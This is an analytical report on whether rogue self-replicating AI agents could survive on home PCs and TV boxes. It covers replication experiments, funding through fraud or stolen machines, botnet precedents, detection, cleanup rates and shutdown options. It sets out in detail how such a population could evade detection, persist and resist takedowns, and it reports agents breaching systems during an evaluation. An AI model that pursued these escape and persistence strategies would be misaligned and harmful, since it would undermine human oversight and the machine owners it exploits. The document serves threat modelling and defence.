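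Small improvements to the harness carry less risk. The notes that Anthropic's agents passed on raised their success rate without any change to the weights, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around an obstacle without being told to improve itself. Such changes can make a population better at jobs it already does, but they are less likely to enable a weak model to handle entirely new problems.

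### Can many weak copies replace one strong one?

Having many copies helps most when a job divides into separate attempts and success is easy to check. If one copy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 45 independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one solution. Guan and colleagues found that single agents in the Toronto worm were fragile, but many copies could keep returning to difficult machines until an attack worked. The copies also shared what they learned and reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine.

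Extra attempts don't help when the chance of success is zero, and copies of the same model don't succeed or fail independently. This lack of independence also weakens voting. If a hundred copies vote on whether an owner has become suspicious, most may make the same mistake.

Some tasks also have steps that must happen in order. Huang and colleagues distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it takes, from its depth, the number of rounds in which an agent must read one result before it can decide what to do next. A population can divide the work among its members, but those rounds still have to happen one after another. Most existing artificial test tasks were shallow, and 94% of those that models solved needed no more than three rounds. Among the researchers' own tasks, the solved ones typically needed about 40.

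The group of 15 TV boxes takes about 13 minutes per step, so 40 rounds would take nearly nine hours, no matter how many other boxes the population had.

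## How would a population get machines and money?

In the replication experiments, researchers supplied the machines and paid the bills. Outside those experiments, a population would have to rent or buy machines, take over other people's, or find people willing to host it.

METR's definition of rogue replication covers AI systems that can acquire the resources they need to run independently of humans, keep them and evade shutdown. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that agents developed over the following six months were very unlikely to be able to do this.

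METR measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Its worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for rogue replication to pose a catastrophic risk. METR's examples of tasks longer than 20 hours included setting up inference that keeps working when hardware fails, which a population on other people's computers would need constantly. METR also expected agents to do worse in practice than on tests. Agents that could finish hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and a rogue population would also have police and fraud investigators working against it.

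Frontier models have since passed time horizons of 20 hours, though on a different set of tasks, so the argument no longer rules them out. It still applies to models that run at home if their horizons are between 3 and 8 hours, as their lag behind the frontier suggests. But it applies best to guarded resources, because an agent that opens bank accounts and rents servers has to get past fraud checks that an agent on an unmonitored computer doesn't face.

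AI companies' own datacenters are another possible source of machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected that to change substantially within months. These agents already have datacenter chips, so being able to run on a gaming card would matter to them only if they left the datacenter.

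### Paying for machines

If a gaming card rents for $0.40 an hour and an H100 datacenter card for $2.50, a 27B model on one gaming card costs about $290 a month, and a large open model on eight H100s costs about $14,400. Real prices vary widely, but at these rates the first copy of the small model needs about one-fiftieth as much income as that of the large one.

Consumer hardware lowers the cost per task much less than it lowers the minimum cost of running an agent, because eight H100s can run dozens of agents at once. The low minimum helps most when a population has just started or has lost nearly everything, since it can then survive on one agent's income.

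A population that pays its own way grows out of its profits. If each copy earns *e* dollars a month and costs *c*, and a new copy needs a month's rent in advance, then each copy can pay for

b = (e − c) ÷ c

new copies a month. A copy that costs $290 and earns $435 can fund a new one every two months. If it earns only $250, it can't pay its own rent, however good it is at copying itself.

A small open-weight model is unlikely to earn much from honest work, because its customers can run the same model themselves. Anyone who wants code from Qwen3.8 27B can get it for little more than the price of electricity. Competition should therefore push the price of such work down towards the cost of inference, leaving almost no profit to pay for new copies.

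A population that turned to crime would have fewer competitors. In business email compromise, for example, criminals impersonate someone a company trusts and get the company to send them money. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts losses from this fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023. The study simulated a campaign aimed at about 1,000 employees. If each employee received 500 tokens of text, a 27B model on a MacBook could write all of it in about six hours, so a population would have plenty of computing power for such a campaign.

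However, the simulated attacker already had access to the company's email accounts, and the model only had to write to employees. A real population would also have to get into the accounts and collect the money without a bank freezing it. Both tasks require more skill than writing emails, and a small model's mistakes would have worse consequences.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an AI that can acquire cryptocurrency can in effect acquire resources in general, since people readily exchange it for goods and services. But an agent that steals ordinary money must first convert it to cryptocurrency, and exchanges that accept bank transfers usually check their customers' identity. Models failed such checks completely in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests.

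Identity checks are a weaker barrier to getting hardware. Some companies that rent out graphics cards ask for very little identification, and an agent with money could hire a person to deal with those that ask for more. An agent that runs on a small model also has more suppliers to choose from, because private owners rent out gaming cards online and electronics shops sell them to anyone. Governments can track datacenter chips by watching a few large manufacturers and buyers, but tracking gaming cards would mean watching tens of millions of households.

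A population that pays for its hardware becomes easier to find as it grows. A thousand copies at $290 each would spend $290,000 a month, and every payment gives a seller or a bank a chance to notice something odd. A population could probably pay for a few dozen gaming cards for a long time, but would have much more trouble paying for enough hardware to rival a company.

### Taking machines over

The owner of a stolen machine pays for the electricity and internet connection and replaces the parts that break. The population can therefore survive without earning an income, which would otherwise be one of its hardest tasks. This is the best argument that consumer hardware makes a rogue population more viable. A population of large models would have to steal time on servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which their owners have good reason to monitor.

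AI agents have already broken into a company's systems. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, about the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the breach.

OpenAI had launched those agents and supplied their models, so the incident is weak evidence about whether a population could support itself. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the incident to distinguish breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

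A simple precaution can also stop an AI-assisted attack. At the same hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told senators that an AI system had rapidly tried thousands of passwords against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. According to Liu, the attack failed because the utility had changed its default login details. Many owners of cheap devices never change theirs, and some devices have no login at all.

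Botnets are the best evidence of how many such machines an intruder can hold. The table gives approximate peak sizes for four large ones.

| Botnet | Peak size | Main devices | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 | Cameras, video recorders, routers | Knocking websites offline |
| Smominru (2018) | 526,000 | Windows servers | Mining cryptocurrency |
| BADBOX 2.0 (2025) | 10 million | TV boxes | Advertising fraud, selling internet access |
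| Kimwolf (2025–26) | 2 million | TV boxes | Selling internet access |

The figure for BADBOX 2.0 comes from Google, which sued the botnet's operators in 2025, and the figure for Smominru comes from the security company Proofpoint. These botnets show that an intruder can control millions of machines at once, but hardly any of those machines could run a useful model. Cameras and routers have far too little memory, TV boxes have only weak graphics hardware, and most servers have no graphics card.

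Cheap devices tend to be poorly secured, which makes them easy to capture. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), two-thirds of the devices in the Kimwolf botnet were Android TV boxes with no built-in security, a type that sells for $40 to $400. Some boxes of this type come with malware already installed. A gaming PC, by contrast, usually runs Windows, which installs security updates automatically and includes antivirus software.

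But captured devices are becoming more powerful. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) describes attackers shifting from routers and cameras to smart TVs and set-top boxes, which have more processing power and equally weak security. If cheap boxes with 16 GB of memory become common, a population could run a mixture-of-experts model on each box instead of splitting it across 15. The memory shortage makes this unlikely in the next year or two.

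### How stable are these botnets?

The size of a botnet is hard to measure. SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* reports roughly 12 million internet addresses linked to the Kimwolf botnet and suggests it may be much larger than earlier estimates. But home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so one device can appear under several. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* counted 2.7 million addresses over three days in December 2025 but never more than 1.83 million in a single day. XLab's estimate of somewhat over 1.8 million devices is therefore more believable than 12 million.

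According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Kimwolf and three other botnets together had more than three million devices in March 2026, including hundreds of thousands in the United States.

Kimwolf gained machines quickly. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security firm Synthient, told KrebsOnSecurity that it nearly doubled in one week in early December. After a takedown of its control servers, he watched it grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

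That speed depended on a weakness at one company, IPIDEA, which sells access to home internet connections and advertised more than 100 million of them. IPIDEA appears to have fixed the weakness at the end of December. A rogue population that relied on a similar weakness might grow quickly for weeks and then find almost no new machines. Its *b* would suddenly fall while its *d* stayed the same, so it could start to shrink.

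A population would exploit such an opening more slowly than an ordinary botnet because it would have to send each device a much larger file and set up inference there. Kimwolf's operators also sold app installs, so a population with money might pay criminals to put its software on devices they had already captured.

### The precedent of illicit mining

Illicit cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for an AI population that runs on stolen computing power. Miners earn coins by having computers do huge numbers of calculations, and some criminals run mining software on other people's machines to avoid paying for hardware and electricity. Inference puts a similar load on a machine, keeping it busy for hours at the owner's expense.

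Proofpoint estimated in January 2018 that the Smominru botnet was mining about 24 Monero coins a day, worth roughly $8,500. Each of its 526,000 machines therefore earned about 1.6 cents a day, or $6 a year. The operators had mined about 8,900 coins by then, which would have taken about a year at that rate. Since criminals have controlled this much computing power for that long, a rogue AI population might be able to do the same.

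The low yield would also make stolen machines a poor source of money. At $0.40 an hour, a rented gaming card costs $9.60 a day, so a population would need about 600 stolen machines mining to pay for one card. The number depends on the price of Monero and the speed of the machines, but even if each machine earned ten times as much, it would still take 60. A population with access to a capable PC would do better to run its model there than to mine coins and rent a card.

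Smominru is weaker evidence about gaming PCs because most of its machines were servers, which run day and night and often have nobody sitting in front of them. A mining program can also run on almost any processor, while an agent needs several gigabytes of free memory. Mining loses little when one machine disappears, but an agent that loses its only machine also loses its notes and unfinished work.

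### Criminals who want the same machines

A population would have to compete for machines with people who already make money from them. According to ThaiCERT, more than 96% of the commands sent to devices in the Kimwolf botnet turned them into proxies, which pass on customers' internet traffic so that it appears to come from someone's home. Kimwolf's operators also sold attacks on websites, and the U.S. Department of Justice says criminals using Kimwolf and three related botnets sometimes demanded extortion payments.

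Criminals also take machines from one another. KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026) reports that Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot indicating they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. Mirai removed some rival malware from the devices it infected. A population on TV boxes would also risk being taken over or removed, especially if its model slowed a box so much that the proxy stopped working.

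Criminals and a rogue AI population may not always need the same resources from a machine. A proxy mainly uses the internet connection, whereas a model uses memory and processing power, so both might be able to run on one device. XLab found two related botnets, Kimwolf and Aisuru, on the same batch of devices, although one group ran both and had no reason to remove either.

The most valuable things to steal from a gaming PC are usually passwords and access to bank accounts, which a thief can copy in minutes and then leave. This theft interferes with a rogue AI population using the same PC only if it alerts the owner, who may then wipe the machine. Criminals have had less reason to hijack the graphics card itself since 2022, when Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency mined on such cards, stopped using mining. But if demand for AI keeps rising, criminals could sell inference on hijacked cards.

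*The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that copies which make money more efficiently would displace the others. That seems right for a population that rents its machines. On stolen machines, a copy that earns nothing and uses only its machine's spare capacity may do better, since earning money would bring it into contact with banks, customers and the police. Selection would then favour copies that do very little, making the population more likely to persist but less likely to have much effect.

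### How many machine-hours could it use?

The computing power a population could take from gaming PCs depends on how many suitable PCs exist, what share of them it captures, how long they are switched on and how much of that time the graphics card is free. The middle column below is a best guess, and the outer columns use less and more favourable assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
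| Suitable PCs | 13 million | 13 million | 50 million |
| Share captured | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| PCs captured | 1,300 | 13,000 | 500,000 |
| Hours on per day | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Share of those hours usable | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Machine-hours per day | 1,300 | 39,000 | 4.5 million |

The figures of 13 million and 50 million PCs come from the earlier estimate based on Steam's survey. The first counts PCs with more than 16 GB of graphics memory, and the second adds those with exactly 16 GB. Smominru is a rough guide to the share captured. It held less than 0.05% of the world's more than one billion Windows machines, so 0.1% assumes an intruder about twice as successful. The hours are guesses. The graphics card is free for only part of them because a 27B model fills most of its memory, and a game started at the same time would stutter or crash.

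In the middle case, the population has the use of 13,000 gaming PCs for three hours a day each, equivalent to 1,625 gaming cards running around the clock. At 40 tokens per second each, those cards would produce about 5.6 billion tokens a day. By the earlier estimate, Kimwolf's two million TV boxes would produce about 4.5 billion a day if they never stopped. Each agent would also run about a hundred times faster on the gaming PCs than on the TV boxes.

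The TV boxes would produce much less in practice because, as XLab notes, people switch them off at night and during holidays. If each box were on half the time, independently of the others, all 15 members of a group would be online together only 0.003% of the time. A population could choose boxes whose owners watch television at the same hours, but it would still have to keep rearranging its groups.

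Renting the middle case's 39,000 machine-hours a day at $0.40 each would cost about $15,600 a day, or $5.7 million a year. That is about 0.2% of the 2023 losses from business email compromise. A population that was good at fraud could rent as much computing power as it would get from capturing 13,000 gaming PCs. One that was bad at fraud but good at breaking into PCs would need the stolen machines. Small models are probably not good at either fraud or breaking into PCs yet.

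The share captured is by far the most uncertain number, since it varies by a factor of 100 between the columns and nobody has tried to capture gaming PCs for this purpose. In the low case, the population would still have 1,300 machines, which could be enough for it to persist if it replaced the ones it lost. The high case is equal to 187,500 gaming cards running constantly, which would still be a small fraction of the computing power in the world's datacenters.

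Switching a PC off slows reproduction, though the copy on it can start again when the owner next turns the machine on. A copy on a PC that is on for six hours a day has a quarter as much time to look for new machines as a copy on a server that is always on. If owners wipe or replace PCs as often as servers, R also falls to a quarter, so a population with an R of 3 on servers would have an R of 0.75 on home PCs and would shrink. Both machines must also be on for the hours it takes to send the model's file, though the agent could finish an interrupted transfer the next day.

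### Finding willing hosts

Some people might run a rogue agent on purpose, out of curiosity, for pay, or because they believed it deserved to exist. There are no good estimates of how many would. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days, so some people care whether a particular model stays available. It is unclear whether they would keep a rogue agent running at home after the police asked them to stop.

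Many people have lent their computers to causes more popular than a rogue AI population would be. Folding@home, which uses home computers for medical research, gained hundreds of thousands of volunteers in the first months of the Covid pandemic. They could see what the project was for and leave whenever they liked. A rogue population would attract far fewer volunteers, particularly if it supported itself through crime.

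A model's small size makes the biggest difference when people host it willingly. Few willing hosts could run a model that needs eight datacenter cards, but a small model can run on a gaming PC they already own, without anyone's permission. A PC that draws 350 watts around the clock uses about 250 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs around $38 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

One willing host can also provide as much computing time as several stolen machines. If one in 10,000 owners of the 13 million suitable PCs left an agent running all day, the population would have 1,300 machines and about 31,000 machine-hours a day, not far below the 39,000 from 13,000 stolen PCs. The hosts could pass identity checks, restart a crashed agent and install better models, so a small model would not have to do the jobs it does worst.

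Such a population would then depend partly on human help, but nobody would control all of it. Each host could switch off one copy, and the others would keep running.

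## Would infected machines be noticed and cleaned?

A copy on an infected machine lasts until somebody removes it or the machine goes out of use. An owner who notices something odd may not remove it, since many people put up with a slow computer for months or don't know how to clean one.

But a language model is much harder to overlook than most malware. A program that steals passwords or relays other people's internet traffic barely affects the computer it runs on. A 27B model fills most of a gaming card's memory, and the card can draw about as much power while the model is writing as it does during a demanding game.

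### What is there to notice?

The signs are similar everywhere, but the people who could see them differ.

| Sign | Company network | Gaming PC | TV box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of weights | Security staff can see large transfers between machines | The internet provider sees the volume but rarely looks | The provider sees what could be 20 minutes of video |
| Full memory | Monitoring software reports it | Games stutter or won't start | Video stutters |
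| Power, heat and noise | Monitoring software records the load | The owner hears the fans | A few extra watts, often no fan |
| Scanning for targets | Intrusion detection looks for it | The provider could see it | The provider could see it |

A gaming PC that ran a model around the clock would use more than a quarter as much electricity as an average American household, and most owners would notice that on the bill. If the model ran for only three hours a day, the extra cost would be under $5 a month, and owners would be more likely to notice the noise. A TV box drawing five extra watts all month would add about 50 cents to the bill.

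Antivirus software would struggle to identify a rogue AI by its model files, because hobbyists install the same open weights and the same programs to run them. Suppose a million people run such models at home and a rogue population has captured 13,000 PCs. If antivirus software raised an alarm whenever it found a 27B model, about 99 in 100 alarms would be false. It would do better to look for the harness, or for signs of how the model got onto the PC.

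The Toronto worm left many signs that security teams already know how to look for. Guan and colleagues report that captured machines sent regular messages over unusual network ports, that the worm added its own login keys to one machine after another, and that it kept trying the same stolen passwords across the network. But they warn that a worm built to hide might not leave such signs.

Security companies also can't rely on seeing the same malicious file again. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), a Russian espionage operation used AI to rebuild its tools automatically whenever security products detected them. Looking for suspicious behaviour, such as a living-room device suddenly trying to log in to strangers' computers, should be more reliable.

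Manufacturers of cheap TV boxes may not help clean infected ones. Spur, a security company, bought several suspicious boxes after reading users' complaints on internet forums, and describes manufacturers who deliberately hide backdoors in their products. These manufacturers are unlikely to send out a fix. Still, some owners evidently do notice odd behaviour, and Spur used Claude to examine the boxes, so AI can help defenders deal with infected devices even when the manufacturer won't.

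### Would the file transfer give it away?

Critics of the replication experiments often point to the size of the files. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that copying a full language model was nothing like copying a small worm. The objection is strong for the 119 GB model that Palisade's agents copied, and stronger for frontier models, which are probably larger.

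The size of a 27B model's 13.5 GB file is a weaker warning sign, since a company's nightly backup may be bigger. The transfer would still stand out if it were between two office computers that had never exchanged files, because they would rarely have a reason to exchange 13.5 GB. A company that monitors traffic between its own machines could catch this, but many companies watch only the traffic that enters or leaves their network.

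In a home, the file could pass for a game download. An average American household uses roughly 700 GB of data a month, so downloading the model would add about 2%. An internet provider can see how much data a customer receives and where it comes from, but if the traffic is encrypted, it can't see that the data is a language model.

Sending the file is more noticeable. It would take up a slow connection's whole upload capacity for about three hours. Video calls would freeze during that time, but home users usually blame their internet provider for this. A copy that sent the model to five new machines a month would upload 67.5 GB, probably more than most households upload in that time.

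The search for new machines would probably expose the copies more than the transfers would. Security researchers run decoy computers, called honeypots, that have no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to get into one is suspect. Suppose that one address in 10,000 is a decoy and that, as in the earlier example, a copy has to contact about 3,000 machines to reproduce once. It has a 26% chance of contacting a decoy each time it reproduces. By the tenth new copy, there is a 95% chance that the population has contacted at least one.

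Researchers would therefore probably learn of a growing population while it was still small. They would know much less about where most of its copies were, and somebody would still have to clean each machine.

### How quickly do people clean infected machines?

Illicit cryptocurrency mining shows why a good detector may not be enough to rid the internet of malicious programs. In 2020, researchers at Google described a detector that caught 97.87% of hidden mining programs in web browsers, with a false-alarm rate of 0.74%. If one web page in a thousand contained a miner, the detector would still raise more than seven false alarms for each miner it caught.

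Criminals made money from machines that had no such detector. Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil estimated in 2019 that illicit miners had produced more than 4% of Monero in circulation.

Cleaning a machine may also achieve little if the owner leaves the original weakness in place. In 2019, the security firm Guardicore found that the Smominru mining botnet had infected about a quarter of its victims more than once. Guan and colleagues expect the same of an AI worm, since surviving copies could reinfect machines that defenders had just cleaned.

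Companies have specialists who look for intruders, but even they need time to find them. Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, reported that in the cases it handled in 2024, intruders had been inside for a median of 11 days before the victim found out. The Toronto worm reached half of its test network in about five days, before a typical victim in Mandiant's cases would have noticed it. But the test network was undefended, and the worm was probably much easier to detect than the human intruders Mandiant investigates.

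Five days is slow for a worm. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of queries the worm has to send to its model for each target. They expect faster hardware and more efficient models to give defenders less time to respond.

For devices in homes, the best measurements come from Orçun Çetin and colleagues, who worked with an internet provider to clean up Mirai, the 2016 botnet of cameras and routers. They followed 220 customers with infected devices. When the provider cut customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Emailing customers had no measurable effect. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any warning to the owners, and few came back.

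This evidence is encouraging for defenders, but a rogue language model could be harder to remove than Mirai. Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so unplugging the device removed it, while a language model stored on disk would still be there after a restart. The provider also had a strong reason to act, because Mirai's devices attacked other people's websites. A provider would have much less reason to disconnect a paying customer over a copy that did almost nothing.

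### What have botnet takedowns achieved?

Police have had their quickest successes against botnets with central servers. Emotet, which criminals used to get into company networks, infected more than 1.6 million computers in the nine months before January 2021, according to the US Justice Department. That month, police from eight countries seized its servers. They used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a file that removed the program in April. Its operators had rebuilt it by November, with help from another botnet.

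GameOver Zeus was harder to stop because its infected PCs passed instructions to one another. It had between 500,000 and a million infected PCs, and researchers' earlier attempts to take it over had failed. In June 2014 the FBI, foreign police and several security companies succeeded by inserting their own machines into the network and cutting the criminals off. About six weeks later, the Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected computers were communicating only with a government-controlled server. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31%.

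The difference between "nearly all" and 31% matters a great deal for a rogue AI population. An infected PC that gets no instructions is mostly harmless, so the authorities could defeat GameOver Zeus without cleaning most of its machines. But a rogue AI copy that runs its own model can decide what to do without instructions. Cutting the copies off from one another would stop them from sharing information or computing power, but stopping them from running would require cleaning the machines, which is slower.

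If GameOver Zeus infections disappeared at a constant rate, a fall of 31% in 39 days means the average infection lasted about 105 days after the takeover.

Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows PCs from late 2008, lasted far longer. By early 2009, a group of companies and researchers had taken control of the internet addresses it used to receive instructions. Six years later, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected. Several countries had set up national centres to clean infected computers, but these had made no visible difference. If Conficker began with six million machines, a rough middle estimate, the average infection lasted more than three years.

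Those machines stayed infected partly because nobody had much reason to clean them. Conficker no longer did anything the machines' owners could see, and some internet providers may have decided it wasn't worth calling customers about. People would be less patient with a language model that slowed down their games, at least if they still used the computer.

PlugX, a spying tool, is perhaps the closest precedent for a population with nobody in charge. One version copied itself onto USB sticks and kept spreading after its operators abandoned it. In 2023, the French security firm Sekoia took over the address that this version reported to, and between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted Sekoia's server every day. The FBI later deleted the program from about 4,200 American computers, using a self-delete command the program's makers had built in. Defenders could delete a rogue population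 this way only if somebody had built a similar command into it.

Botnets of cheap devices have recovered quickly after takedowns. Researchers and companies disrupted part of BADBOX 2.0 in March 2025, when they estimated it had about a million devices. By July, Google counted 10 million, though some of the increase may reflect better counting. Kimwolf was back at two million devices within days of one takedown. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities seized the servers and web domains behind Kimwolf and three other botnets. This took away the operators' means of control, but the insecure TV boxes remained plugged in.

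### How long must a copy last for the population to grow?

The reproduction number can be written in terms of what defenders and copies do each day:

R = attempts per day × success rate × days until removal.

Suppose that every two days a copy tries to spread to a machine that could run the model, and that it succeeds 33% of the time, the rate of Palisade's 27B model. If copies last ten days on average, R, the average number of new copies each one makes, is 0.5 × 0.33 × 10 = 1.65, and the population doubles about every 11 days. If they last five days, R is 0.83, and the population halves about every 20 days. Copies must last just over six days on average for the population not to shrink.

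This example is illustrative, but the cleanup records give some idea of how long real infections last. The table uses the example's attempts and success rate, on the assumption that infections disappear at a constant rate.

| Machines | Average life | R |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai devices, provider cuts customers off | 5.5 days | 0.9 |
| Mirai devices, no warning to owners | 10 to 16 days | 1.7 to 2.7 |
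| Company networks in Mandiant's cases | 16 days until discovery | 2.6 |
| GameOver Zeus PCs after the takeover | 105 days | 17 |
| Conficker PCs | More than 3 years | About 200 |

No population would reach the values in the last two rows, because it would run out of suitable machines. The rows still show how little a copy has to do to replace itself when nobody looks after its machine. At Conficker's rate of cleanup, attacking about one suitable machine a year would be enough.

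The number of attempts per day is the least certain quantity. Palisade's agents could have made more than 20 attempts a day, but only because the researchers supplied every target. At the speed Anthropic's researchers estimated for TV boxes, a small model could make 0.5 to 0.9 attempts a day. Finding a suitable machine could take far longer than an attempt at either speed. If each copy found one only every 50 days, and copies lasted as long as the average GameOver Zeus infection, the population would have an R of 0.7 and would shrink.

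Palisade measured a 33% success rate on easy targets, so the rate on real targets is probably lower. It would rise with better models and fall with security updates and stronger passwords.

Palisade's public simulator, which The Decoder describes as an extrapolation from the measured results, models replication without these limits. Under ideal conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to Live in the Future. The number of copies would double every 53 minutes, about 290 times as fast as in the ten-day example. Palisade presents the 13,000 figure as an upper bound. Reaching it would require an endless supply of vulnerable machines, no effective defenders and copies that replicate about as well as Claude does.

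Infections would also last much longer on some machines than on others, which a single average doesn't show. Suppose half the copies are on machines where infections last five days on average, and half are on neglected machines where they last 100. If the copies stopped reproducing, 74% of those on neglected machines would still be running after a month, compared with 0.25% of the others. Almost all the surviving copies would be on machines that nobody was checking, so the population would become harder to remove with each round of cleaning.

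### Could anyone shut it down?

Landymore quotes Jeffrey Ladish's prediction that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI spread over thousands of computers. Zhou and Freeman make the weaker claim that a population on household devices would be "challenging to shut down". The history of botnets supports the weaker claim. Conficker and PlugX both survived serious efforts to remove them, even though neither could devise new ways to infect machines.

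However, defenders can still act against a population of thousands of infected computers. Botnets a hundred times that size have lost most of their machines or become harmless. Ladish's claim would be true of a population that kept R above 1 after defenders responded, but no experiment has tested whether a population could do that.

A single takedown wouldn't determine whether a population lasts. If defenders removed 95% of a population at once but changed nothing else, and it had been doubling every 11 days, it would return to its old size in about seven weeks. To make it shrink for good, defenders have to lower R below 1, either by reducing the number of machines that copies can get into or by removing each copy sooner.

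Microsoft can fix a weakness on hundreds of millions of Windows PCs with a security update, and it also distributes a tool that removes common malware. In September 2007 it updated the tool to remove the Storm worm, which ran a peer-to-peer botnet, and within weeks the tool had cleaned more than 250,000 PCs. Storm had no central server, but Microsoft could reach the infected machines because nearly all of them ran its software.

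An AI population might respond to such an update by finding another weakness, which Storm could not do without its human operators. Defenders would then have to issue further updates, but they would have stronger models and data from millions of machines. The population would be most likely to survive on PCs that no longer receive updates.

No company has comparable control over cheap TV boxes, though these are also the devices on which a rogue AI population could do the least. Internet providers could disconnect infected boxes, as in the Mirai study, and shops could stop selling the worst brands. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new connected devices since 2024, so there should be fewer easy targets as people replace old devices.

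Companies can limit spread by restricting which machines can reach one another. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small parts and checking every request for access, including those from inside the network. Under the reproduction formula, a copy that can reach only two suitable machines can produce at most two new copies, however long it survives. Guan and colleagues also suggest that organisations use AI to find their own weaknesses first, and that they test and install patches faster.

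International cooperation would be harder. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants had to advise the US president during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that mistook a rogue population for a foreign state's operation might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to clean up the machines.

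Governments might consider far more drastic measures against a rogue AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI against the rogue one. Each might fail and could itself do enormous damage.

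An internet shutdown would work especially poorly against a population that runs its own models. It would stop the population from spreading to new machines, but copies already running could continue. If infections lasted ten days on average, half would be gone after a week. If they lasted as long as Conficker's, fewer than 1% would be gone. The shutdown would also block the security updates that defenders use to clean machines, and the surviving copies could start spreading again when the internet came back.

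No government would do this to remove a population that caused no more trouble than an ordinary botnet. The last few thousand copies might then survive, as Conficker did, because removing them would cost more than leaving them alone.

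## Is a population on consumer machines more viable than one on rented chips or commercial AI services?

"More viable" needs a comparison, because home computers are only one of the places where a rogue AI population could run. It could get its inference in at least four ways:

- A datacenter population runs a strong model on rented or stolen datacenter chips.
- A service population copies only text files and pays AI companies to run the model. Its members are known as "personality self-replicators", because the files hold an agent's instructions, memories and character.
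- A home population runs a small model on consumer machines.
- A mixed population has a few strong machines that run the model for many weak ones, as in the Toronto worm's design.

The costs below are for the smallest population that could work, at the rental prices used earlier.

| | Datacenter | Service | Home | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Large open-weight models, or stolen closed ones | Frontier models, with their makers' safeguards | At least six months behind the frontier | That of the strong machines' model |
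| Speed of each agent (tokens/s) | Hundreds | Tens to hundreds | Tens on a gaming card, 0.4 on 15 TV boxes | Fast until too many devices ask at once |
| Monthly cost | $14,400 | About $30 | $290, or nothing if stolen | That of one strong machine |
| Where to cut it off | A few chip owners | A few AI companies | Each machine, or a shared supplier | The strong machines |
| Recovery | Slow and expensive | Almost instant, unless every company refuses | Weeks to months | Fast if a strong machine survives |

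### Capability, speed and cost

A population that uses commercial AI services gets the best models, but those models may refuse to help an agent spread, and the companies that run them can read the requests. A population on rented chips can use a large open-weight model that someone has trained not to refuse. This currently gives it an advantage over a population on consumer machines, because GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete Anthropic's eight-device test, is too large for a gaming card. A population on consumer machines has to wait for a small model that can do the same.

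Datacenter chips cost more to start with, but not necessarily more per agent. If a server with eight H100s runs 50 agents at once, its rent is $288 per agent, almost exactly the price of a gaming card. A population that can already pay for 50 agents would get a stronger, faster model for the same money by moving to a datacenter.

A population that uses commercial AI services can start with even less money than one on home computers. Suppose an AI company charges $10 per million tokens. An agent that uses 100,000 tokens a day then pays $30 a month, and an idle agent pays nothing. An agent that runs around the clock would pay less with its own gaming card, which at 40 tokens per second generates about 104 million tokens a month for $290. The company would charge $1,040 for the same amount. Home computers are therefore the cheapest option for a population that steals them, finds willing hosts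 or works constantly, but not for one that pays for its computing and is idle most of the time.

### How many places could someone cut it off?

Suppose a population depends on *k* separate suppliers of inference, and defenders have a probability *q* of cutting off each one within a month. If those outcomes are independent, the chance that defenders cut off all of them is

P = qᵏ.

If *q* is 90%, a population that rents from three cloud companies has a 73% chance of losing everything. A population on 1,300 home PCs has practically no chance of that, and about 130 of its machines would still be running at the end of the month.

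This is the home population's main advantage, and it depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A removal tool that Microsoft sent to every Windows PC could reach most of the 1,300 at once.

For a service population, *k* is the number of companies that sell it access to models, so a million agents that rely on three companies have a *k* of three. Those companies would still have to pick out the agents among millions of ordinary customers, many of whom also run automated software. *k* will grow as open-weight models improve, because dozens of hosting companies can sell access to the same downloadable model.

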